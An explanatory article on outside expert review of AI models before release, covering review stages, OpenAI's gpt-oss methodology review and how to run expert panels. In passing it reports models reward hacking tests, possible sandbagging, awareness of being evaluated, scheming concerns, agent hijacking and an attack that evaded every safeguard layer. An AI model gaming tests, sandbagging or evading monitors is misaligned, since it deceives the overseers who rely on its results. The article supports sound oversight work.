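# Using independent outside experts to review AI systems during development

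## What outside review of an unfinished AI system is

In an outside review of an unfinished AI system, the company developing it asks people outside the company to judge it before the public can use it. A reviewer may be a lone virologist, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit such as METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own. Some reviewers test the model, while others read the developer's tests and judge whether the results support the developer's conclusions about safety.

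Few laws require outside review during development, so the developer mostly decides whom to invite, what to show them and how long they get. An outsider's approval can therefore mean a great deal or almost nothing. It is hard to judge when an outside opinion deserves more trust than the developer's own.

### From training to release

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Workers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes that data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but still needs refining for any particular use. In post-training,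 the developer shows the model worked examples, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, alternating this with tests until the model meets the specification. Engineers then connect it to other components, such as a chat window, web search and content filters. Finally, the developer deploys the system to its own staff or to the public, and then makes a long series of updates.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which are used for safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training, then judges the risk from the release candidate together with the trend leading up to it. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to explain how it tested the model.) Some of the biology tests used a "helpful-only" checkpoint, a version without safeguards,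 because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Experts therefore often test a different version from the one the public gets.

Staff also start using a model before outsiders can. Anthropic's researchers worked extensively with Mythos 5.1 before its release. The company also has two other models that it does not plan to release, so a review conducted only at launch would never cover them.

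*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) describes how a model can cause harm before its release. Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, as soon as they exist. An employee can misuse a model that nobody outside knows about. A model with aims its developer did not intend could sabotage research from inside the company. METR still wanted tests before release, but asked developers to also check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

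Anthropic tried an early check of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview before its staff began using the model on February 24, 2026. The system card, published six weeks later, has a section on the check. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the card, a team from across the company had 24 hours and ran about twelve lines of assessment in parallel. The team found no coherent misaligned goals, but the most worrying behaviour turned up only later, during monitored internal use. The team members were insiders who knew the model's history, so outsiders with the same 24 hours would probably have done worse.

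What a reviewer can still change depends on when the reviewer arrives:

| Point in development | What a reviewer can examine | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts and test plans | Whether to train the model, and how to test it |
| During post-training | Checkpoints, training data, reward signals | The training itself, including a return to an earlier checkpoint |
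| Before internal use | An early working model | Which staff may use it, and how closely to monitor them and it |
| Before public release | A near-final model with its safeguards | The safeguards, the launch date, the decision to launch |
| After release | The finished product | Patches and filters, but only on copies the developer controls |

Most outside reviews have taken place at the stage in the fourth row. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for reviewing at the stage in the second. Apollo, a British evaluator, worries about scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not want. A middle checkpoint might show signs of scheming that further training might then hide. Testing during training can also run alongside the work, whereas testing a final checkpoint delays the launch. One objection is that training data and methods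 are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo also admits to being very uncertain that scheming is easier to catch early, and it has a stake in the answer because it intends to carry out such reviews itself. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms OpenAI offered Apollo four months later, which included training checkpoints and relevant training data.

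Another option is to schedule reviews independently of launch dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed one-month period.

### Why ask outsiders at all

Developers bring in outside experts partly because they know things the developer's staff do not. For example, OpenAI gave the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the computers that the agent could reach and impersonate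 the user on other websites. Finding it took people who understood both ordinary hacking and the unusual weaknesses of AI agents.

The other reason is that the developer wants to find the system safe, because a finding of danger can delay a launch while competitors go ahead. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, it is easy to rationalize cutting the tests short. Even if the developer does careful, honest work, Apollo points out that the evidence is still private, so outsiders have little reason to believe the conclusion.

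These two reasons call for different reviewers. A virologist on the developer's payroll can still fill a gap in its knowledge, but if the worry is the developer's bias, the reviewer's financial ties to the developer matter a good deal. Insiders will usually know more than either kind of reviewer about the developer's training runs, and Apollo concedes that developers have far more context on them than a third party could build up.

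An outside opinion should count for more when the reviewer knows the subject better or has less at stake in the answer, and has also seen enough to judge. Anthropic's criteria are close to this. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports four: expertise, including the ability to notice when a test has failed; financial and operational independence; sufficient access, including to how the developer trained the model and how its safeguards work; and freedom to publish. Freedom to publish matters because the public has no reason to trust a review if the reviewer cannot disclose the problems they find.

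### The forms of review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's outside reviews into three forms.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders run their own tests on the model. For GPT-5, outside organisations examined whether the model could work alone for long stretches, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, and those testing for biology and cybersecurity risks received versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading this can reveal whether a model is underperforming on purpose.

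In a methodology review, outsiders judge the developer's tests and reasoning without repeating the tests. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders have the equipment to rerun the experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that a reviewer who checks only the design of a test cannot catch mistakes in running it. It also considers such reviews most useful early, while the developer can still improve the design.

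In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgement in a structured form. OpenAI asked biologists to work through their own scenarios with helpful-only models, then score how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. Anthropic does something similar, and its results for Mythos 5.1 show that such judgements can vary widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third rated it 0.

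OpenAI distinguishes its three forms of outside review from red teaming, in which people attack particular safeguards to see whether they break. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) instead classifies reviews by purpose. A review can confirm the developer's work, try a different method on the same question, or supply skills and staff the developer lacks. Under this scheme, red teaming counts as review, and so does replication, in which outsiders rerun the developer's tests to check the results. Replication doesn't clearly fit any of OpenAI's three forms.

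Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, draws a simpler distinction that applies across both schemes, between producing new facts and analysing existing evidence. Independent evaluations and expert probing produce new facts, while methodology reviews analyse existing evidence. The two kinds of work may require quite different skills. Shlegeris expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter and the developer to report the rest.

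One example of analysis is METR's (2026) review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company sets out its argument about how much danger its models pose. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of what Anthropic gave the reviewers: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers doing this kind of work can catch a bad inference, but they are much less able to catch a missing fact, since they may have no way of knowing what the developer left out.

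Outside reviews often combine testing the model with assessing information from its developer, and a review's label can suggest more testing and a broader conclusion than the reviewers offered. METR's contribution to the Mythos 5.1 system card, for example, appears under the heading "External testing". METR did test the model on three tasks, with 10 business days of access, but it relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic fairly cites this as consistent with its own finding of low risk, but METR had also stated that it was not checking whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

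All of these forms differ from public testing after release. Once a model is out, anyone with access can test it, publish the results and let others repeat the work without the developer's permission. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks three of them, all on Chinese models, as having no company involvement. This freedom makes the results much easier to trust, but the tester normally gets only the finished product, and gets it too late to affect the launch. If the model's weights are downloadable, the developer cannot recall the copies even if testing finds a problem. The CAISI work on ChatGPT Agent combined both kinds of testing, since the team had early access to learn how the system worked and then attacked the released version.

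### From the 2023 pilots to late 2026

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in the first half of 2023. It called the exercises informal pilots or research collaborations, and publicly corrected people who thought an independent auditor was now watching the developers. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither a right nor a duty to report its findings to outsiders. Nobody had formally agreed that those findings would affect the decision to release. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems than the ones it tested.

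Little outside review followed for a while. In 2024 a blogger who tracks developers' safety practices complained that they hardly used outside evaluators, and could find only one recent case of access before release, which looked minimal. The complaint was broadly right but slightly too harsh. Google had also given outside groups several weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and let them switch off its safety filters, which the blogger later added to the post. But METR's own list has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, and the next entry is GPT-4o, whose text version OpenAI had already released.

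The reasons so little happened are less clear. Anthropic had said that working with METR took a lot of engineering support. A commenter who claimed inside knowledge attributed that to ordinary disorder, as Anthropic was rebuilding its systems and both organisations were changing their contacts. To METR, the developers' reluctance to share looked like a bigger obstacle than its own capacity. By 2025 access had improved in at least one respect. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that outside reviewers of its o3 model had received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints.

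By July 2026, Apollo Research was describing outside testing before release as largely standard practice. In October, six METR staff received office space and internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI announced embedded reviewers from four organisations in November, but researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the reviewers' access was far narrower than an employee's.

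### The decisions in arranging a review

Anyone arranging a review has to settle the following, roughly in this order, because early choices limit later ones. For instance, a question about training data is pointless if the reviewer will see only the finished model.

1. What should the reviewer answer, and at which stage of development? The agreed list of questions, including those the review will leave alone, is its scope.
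2. Does the question need one specialist team or a broad panel?
3. Who chooses the reviewers? The developer can do it, or it can hand the choice to an intermediary, a third party that selects and often pays them.
4. Which facts could bias the people involved, such as who is paying or which answer the developer hopes for, and is it possible to hide them?
5. Which ties to the developer should rule a reviewer out?
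6. What may reviewers see and publish, and what may the developer remove from their report?
7. Can they do the work from outside, or do they need to sit inside the company for weeks or months?
8. Should they also judge the developer's written argument that the system is safe?
9. How must the developer respond to the findings, by what date, and how much of the response should the public see?

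## Asking reviewers a narrow question

A developer who asks "Is this model safe to release?" will get an opinion that is very hard to check. The answer depends on what the model can do, who will use it, which safeguards surround it and how much risk people should accept, and no reviewer can examine all of that in a few weeks. Reviewers can far more easily answer "Could someone with a few million dollars of computing retrain this model until it beats biologists on these four tests?", because they can look at the training method and the tests and point out what is missing. But the developer learns much less from that answer about whether the model is safe to release, and people who hear only that experts reviewed the model may not realise how narrow the question was.

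### Writing the question

Government agencies faced this problem long before AI developers did. The US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review*, printed in the Federal Register (2005), set rules for federal agencies that send scientific work to outside experts. OMB calls the reviewers' written instructions the "charge" and wants agencies to write it before they choose the reviewers. OMB thinks review works best when the charge asks specific technical questions and also invites a broad judgement of the whole product. TERA, an organisation that runs peer reviews of scientific documents, usually drafts the charge in consultation with the sponsors and authors, and it too asks for general comments as well as answers to specific questions.

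OMB also tells agencies to keep policy out of the charge. Reviewers may judge whether a conclusion follows reasonably from the evidence, but the government decides how much uncertainty or precaution is acceptable. An AI developer can divide the work the same way. However, it has a weaker case than a government for keeping the final decision to itself, because it is a private company and much of the risk falls on other people.

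For an unfinished AI system, a good question has five parts:

1. A claim that could turn out to be false. "We take biological risk seriously" doesn't qualify, but "fine-tuning cannot bring this model up to expert level" does.
2. The exact version of the system, including its safeguards and tools. OpenAI's researchers studied a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss, for example, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the published scores for the released model.
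3. The evidence the reviewer will receive. For a methodology review, the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) suggests test specifications, the theory behind each test, scoring rules and statistical methods.
4. A deadline that leaves the developer time to act on the answer.
5. What would count as a negative answer. Without this, the developer can treat even a fatal criticism as a suggestion for next time.

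### Stating the claim and checking the test

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives advice on the first of these parts. It asks evaluators to state which kind of claim a test supports, because different claims need different set-ups. Test results depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry after a mistake. A model may complete a long task in one harness but never in a simpler one.

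| Claim | Set-up it needs | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest harness, tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | The set-up, the effort and cost, and why the set-up is realistic |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | The shared set-up and its known limits |
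| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary in question | The attack, its budget and the exact safeguards in place |

The answer can depend heavily on the model's budget of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). When the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million in its simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the largest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should describe a score like this as a lower bound on what the model can do. The question "Can the model break into this network?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a token budget.

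A score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to budget, and OpenAI asks evaluators to look for five of them. In reward hacking, the model gets credit by exploiting a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Contamination, where the model saw the answers in training or can find them online, also inflates scores. Refusals lower scores, and so does sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. Broken tasks, with missing files or wrong answer keys, can distort a score in either direction.

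Developers often claim that a model is safe because it *cannot* do something, and the dangerous errors for such claims are those that lower its score. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by creating a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead to the removal of some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% of the comparison runs. It may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested, so its good scores are weaker evidence that it doesn't sandbag.

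OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but most of this advice would make the tests harder to pass. One exception is its warning that too generous an attack budget could overstate a danger. The warning is fair, but it is also convenient for a developer to raise after a bad result, so the developer and reviewers should agree on the budget before testing begins. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, so the playbook is much less helpful to anyone asking a reviewer about scheming.

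### The gpt-oss review

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, whose weights attackers would be able to download and retrain. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model as an attacker might. They trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, then trained one version on biology, with web browsing, and another on hacking puzzles. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

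The retraining tested whether the model could get near "High" capability, a threshold in OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model mostly scored below OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High.

Before running the experiments on gpt-oss itself, OpenAI sent the method to three reviewers: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. METR published its part of the review, including the scope rules. OpenAI would consider a recommendation if it met all of these conditions:

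- It would help draw out the model's dangerous capabilities, or add evaluations.
- It was relevant to catastrophic risk.
- OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days, with data it could obtain.

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a retrained version of o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers also had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the researchers. This was good timing for a methodology review, and OMB likewise advises agencies to have outsiders check the data and model behind a risk assessment before paying to run it. The drawback was that the reviewers based their recommendations on preliminary results from a different model.

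METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as high-urgency. Its own count of what OpenAI implemented comes out like this ("elicitation" means getting a model to show the most it can do):

| Type of recommendation | All: implemented / made | High-urgency: implemented / made |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 5 / 7 (71%) | 4 / 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 2 / 6 (33%) | 1 / 1 |
| Mitigations | 0 / 1 | none made |
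| Other information | 1 / 3 | 0 / 1 |
| Total | 8 / 17 | 5 / 6 |

Urgency explains more than type does about which recommendations OpenAI implemented. It implemented five of the six urgent recommendations and only three of the other 11. Across all 17, OpenAI seems to have been much readier to improve its existing experiments than to add new tests. Among the 11 that were not urgent, however, it implemented one of three on elicitation and one of five on additional evaluations, and with numbers this small the difference means little.

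The table adds up to eight, while METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The wider totals are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports 22 recommendations from all three reviewers, 12 of them urgent, and says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. Subtracting METR's share leaves the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. A public list of each recommendation, its author and its outcome would let readers check the count.

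The six urgent recommendations show how specific a reviewer can be when the question is narrow:

- Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. This test mattered most because o3 had already passed the expert baseline on the other three of four biology tests. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.
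- Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing protocols, then trained gpt-oss to spot them.
- Show how scores change when the model gets more computing power at the time of answering. On one biology test, letting several copies of the model vote on each answer brought no further gain. On professional-level hacking puzzles, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75%.
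- Spell out the computing power, skill and data that a low-resource attacker would have. OpenAI described its assumed attacker in the paper.
- Report how often the model refused before and after retraining, and separate refusals from genuine failures. OpenAI published results for a version trained only to stop refusing.
- Give clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and justify them. METR counts this one as only partly addressed.

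OpenAI's first reply about the criteria was that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning ones fixed in advance, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning or the procedure. METR was therefore helping OpenAI find out whether a model could cross thresholds that METR did not know.

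### What the scope left out

METR did not evaluate whether releasing the weights was wise or make an overall assessment of what the model could do. OpenAI asked it to check whether the justifications for the thresholds were clear, not whether they were valid. The scope also excluded attackers better funded than the one OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

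The 14-day rule is easy to defend, since advice that arrives too late can't improve the launch. But the worst flaw in an experiment may take the longest to fix, and under this rule, recommending a three-month fix was out of scope. METR does not report holding anything back for this reason, though Wallace and colleagues concede some weaknesses that look slow to fix. Their hacking data had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and they did not try adding back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

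The rules had another gap. They asked METR for recommendations, and METR published no verdict on the method as a whole, so it's unclear what a negative answer would have looked like. OpenAI could have asked something like this:

> We claim that an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to High capability in biology. We attach the draft paper, a description of the training data, the test transcripts and the scores at which we would call a model High. Please tell us within ten business days whether our experiment would detect a model that reached those scores. Answer no if you can name a training method or test we left out that such an attacker could use and that might change the result.

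METR could not have answered this fully with the material it had, because OpenAI never shared the scores.

OpenAI's public summaries made the review sound broader than it was. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) says near the top, "Our methodology was reviewed by external experts," and mentions new safety standards for open-weight models in the same sentence. Further down, it says that three expert groups made recommendations, that OpenAI adopted many of them, and that the findings informed its decision to release. A reader could easily conclude that the experts had supported the release, although METR never considered whether the models should be released. The model card has a similar problem because it says the reviewers' job was to "review and validate" the method. OpenAI later wrote that the reviewers had found gaps relevant to the decision and that the feedback process had addressed them, although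 METR still considered one of its urgent points only partly resolved.

OpenAI was more careful elsewhere. The model card lists three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected and gives its reasons, and Wallace and colleagues state that their paper makes no final determination of the model's risk. The narrow scope was therefore public, but people who read only the launch announcement would have missed it.

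### Keeping the question narrow without misleading anyone

A narrow question is still the better choice for most reviews before a launch, because it is quick to answer and others can check the result. METR could compare each of its six urgent points with the published paper, which nobody could do with a general opinion that the release was fine. A narrow question also exposes less confidential material. METR worked from a draft, a description of data and some transcripts, and OpenAI did not have to hand over its training software. Broader questions suit a panel, or a review of the developer's whole risk report.

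Readers may take a narrow answer as approval of the whole release. Developers can largely prevent this by publishing the scope of the review alongside the result. OMB requires something similar of US agencies, which must publish the instructions given to reviewers when outsiders review a highly influential scientific assessment. Publishing the scope won't stop a developer from choosing questions it expects to do well on, but it lets outsiders see which questions the developer avoided.

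Reviewers should also list the questions the developer did not ask them. METR did this, though partly in footnotes, but OpenAI's launch announcement left the limits out. A developer that cites a review should state the review's main limit alongside the citation. OpenAI could have written: "METR recommended 17 improvements to our fine-tuning study. It did not assess whether we should release the model."

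## Consulting a broad panel, and when to prefer it

Asking experts a narrow question only helps a developer who already suspects what is wrong. In 2024 OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak. Its system card describes four rounds of testing between March and June, from 10 people on an early checkpoint to 65 on near-final versions. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. In one test recording, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and continues in a voice much like the tester's. A biologist hired to check what the model knew about viruses would probably never have come across this.

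Panels have grown since then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours attacking that model, or about 12 hours each. The *GPT-5.5* system card reports that OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. The quality of these reviews depends less on such totals than on what the developer asked and how it combined the answers.

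### Running the panel

Ecologists, engineers and military planners have long had to combine the opinions of many experts, and their methods usually make people write down an answer before they talk. In an open discussion, later speakers tend to drift towards whoever spoke first or has the highest rank. Victoria Hemming, Mark Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, recommend private estimates, then a discussion, then a second round of private estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, and nobody has to agree at the end of it. For an unfinished AI model, the steps might be:

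1. Recruit people who are likely to make different mistakes. OpenAI hired 19 biologists to attack GPT-5. Half had substantial experience attacking its earlier models, and it chose the other half for their background in computational biology.
2. Let each person try the model and write down a judgement alone.
3. Use a fixed scale, and ask for reasons. Comparisons are often easier than absolute scores. OpenAI had 25 people from defence, intelligence and law enforcement compare GPT-5 with the older o3, without knowing which was which, and they judged GPT-5 safer 65% of the time.
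4. Show everyone the scores and reasons, let them discuss, and collect a second private score.
5. Combine the second scores by a rule chosen in advance, and publish the spread as well as the average. An average would have hidden how sharply Anthropic's three chemists disagreed about Mythos 5.1.

In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panel members never meet. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own, usually over several rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires, the highest answer was about twice the lowest.

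The seven experts may have come to agree by drifting towards the middle, without becoming more accurate. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments with answers that researchers could check. Delphi groups beat a plain average of individual answers by 12 studies to two, and beat ordinary discussion by five to one, with a few ties. This is encouraging, but many of the experiments had students answer general-knowledge questions, which is a poor stand-in for having virologists judge a new model.

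Another approach gives more weight to experts who have shown that they judge well. Roger Cooke set out the best-known version in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The organiser includes some calibration questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts get more weight when about 90% of their ranges contain the truth and the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Even eminent experts get no weight if that percentage is too far off.

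Colson and Cooke (2017) tested performance weighting on 33 professional studies, using some of the calibration questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check them. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a combined score for accuracy and precision. The gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did slightly better on statistical accuracy alone.

An AI developer could use the idea with little extra work, because it often has unpublished results showing how human scientists did on its tests. It could ask panel members to predict those results. Someone who badly misjudges what a PhD biologist can do in the lab should probably have less say about what a novice could do with the model's help.

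### What the biology experts found

OpenAI's biology panels were much simpler. The *ChatGPT agent* system card describes seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity who each spent three to five hours using a helpful-only version of the model and then completed a survey. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at an average of about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. The model came close to a specialist at supplying knowledge and solving laboratory problems, but did worse at operating tools such as biological design software, possibly because of technical glitches.

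The experts also judged novice uplift, or how much the model would help someone with little training. They thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. OpenAI concluded it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability as a precaution. OpenAI says it ran a similar exercise for GPT-5, but its account doesn't give the size of the panel or the scores.

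Each expert picked different tasks, and the average doesn't show how much they disagreed, so I shouldn't treat the 7.7 as a measure of danger.

The uplift ratings are even weaker evidence, because the experts were guessing how well other people would do. Observing real novices is a more direct check. OpenAI did this in a test of GPT-5's safeguards and found no significant uplift, but that result applies to the model with safeguards, and the experts had judged a version without them.

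Combining expert answers helps when a question has a right answer. On ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the consensus of 19 PhD scientists scored 54%, while the median scientist scored 42%. On another test, of hands-on knowledge that rarely appears in print, the consensus scored 80%, while the expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Every model OpenAI tested scored between 63% and 80%. OpenAI reported both comparisons, but a developer could have reported only the one that gave the headline it wanted, either "beats most experts" or "falls short of experts". Developers should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the scores.

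### Why size helps some questions more than others

Suppose *n* experts each score a model, their errors are typically the same size, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*. (At 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 they are identical.) If one expert's error has variance *s*, the error of the average has variance *s*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing *s* by that gives the effective size of the panel, the number of fully independent experts whose average would be equally accurate:

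effective size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A panel of 20 experts with a correlation of 0.3 has an effective size of 20/6.7, or about 3 independent experts. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985) analysed this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The effective size cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at 0.3 a thousand experts count as fewer than 3.4. At the same correlation, OpenAI's seven biologists would count as 2.5.

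Looking for flaws is different, because only one person has to find each flaw. If each of *n* testers independently has a chance *p* of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, five testers have a 41% chance of finding the flaw, and 20 have an 88% chance.

| People on the panel | Effective size for an averaged score (*r* = 0.3) | Chance of finding the flaw (*p* = 10%) |
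|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 41% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 65% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 88% |
| 100 | 3.3 | over 99% |

The values of *r* and *p* are illustrative, but the contrast holds for a wide range of them. Going from five people to 20 barely improves an averaged score but more than doubles the chance of finding the flaw. A smaller panel can do as well if its members have more expertise. Three specialists who each have a 50% chance of spotting the flaw match the 20 testers, provided the developer knows which specialists to hire. A developer should therefore use a broad panel to discover unknown problems and a few specialists with relevant expertise to settle a defined claim.

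The testing of GPT-5's biological safeguards fits this rule fairly well. By then the claim was well defined, namely that nobody could get dangerous biological information past all the safeguards. People made 28,367 attempts to attack the model through an online arena run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. They submitted 277 high-quality reports, which came down to six distinct kinds of attack. OpenAI checked 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute, which had seen the monitor's design and the reasoning of the models behind it, found an attack that evaded every layer. The institute had an advantage because it knew things the crowd didn't, but that knowledge is a large part of being well placed.

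A broad panel also creates a lot of sorting work. The 19 biologists filed 46 reports in about 380 hours, and OpenAI judged three of the reports practically useful for developing a biological weapon. Two outside groups looking for prompt injections (hidden instructions that hijack a model) reported 47 findings, 10 of them notable. A discovery panel's findings should never be averaged, because a flaw is real even if only one tester in 20 finds it.

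### Shared blind spots and diluted responsibility

The 88% chance of finding the flaw depends on the testers searching independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the flaw is somewhere nobody on the panel would look, and that each tester has a 20% chance of spotting it if it is anywhere else. Each tester's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 finds the flaw falls to 49%. Adding 20 more testers who look in the same places would raise that by less than one percentage point, while adding one person with a 20% chance of spotting a flaw in the neglected area would raise it by 10 points.

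Recruiting experts from more fields is therefore more useful than just recruiting more experts. The developer can also create a blind spot by giving every tester the same briefing and examples. OpenAI's 19 biologists shared a chat channel so they could build on each other's discoveries. This probably helped them develop promising attacks, but it may also have drawn them towards the same ones. Having them work alone for the first few days and share afterwards would keep most of the benefits of both independence and collaboration.

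People may also try less hard when they know that many others are looking. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each act independently 31% of the time, the chance that at least one acts is 84%, which is no better than one person who thinks they are alone. Paid testers should be less prone to this than the students were, because looking for problems is their job. Still, a developer can guard against it by giving each person a named area and asking for a signed answer, even if the answer is "I found nothing".

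### Questions of value

Some questions have no right answer, such as whether a chatbot should write erotica for adults, or how much risk a company may impose on people who never use its product. Averaging many opinions cannot cancel errors on these questions, and a few specialists have no special authority to settle them. A broad panel is still worth consulting because people who will live with a decision should have a say in it. The panel should report its disagreements in full, since a split may be the most useful thing the developer learns.

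The choice of panel members can itself cause a dispute. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on matters such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met, so we can't tell whether its advice would have been useful.

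OpenAI's council lasted long enough to give the company advice it did not welcome. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the members, who specialize in mental health, child development and related fields, and stated that OpenAI would still make the decisions. Some members had already helped it choose which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents of a teenager in distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also credits the council, along with a network of more than 260 physicians, with helping to shape a feature that can alert someone the user has chosen.

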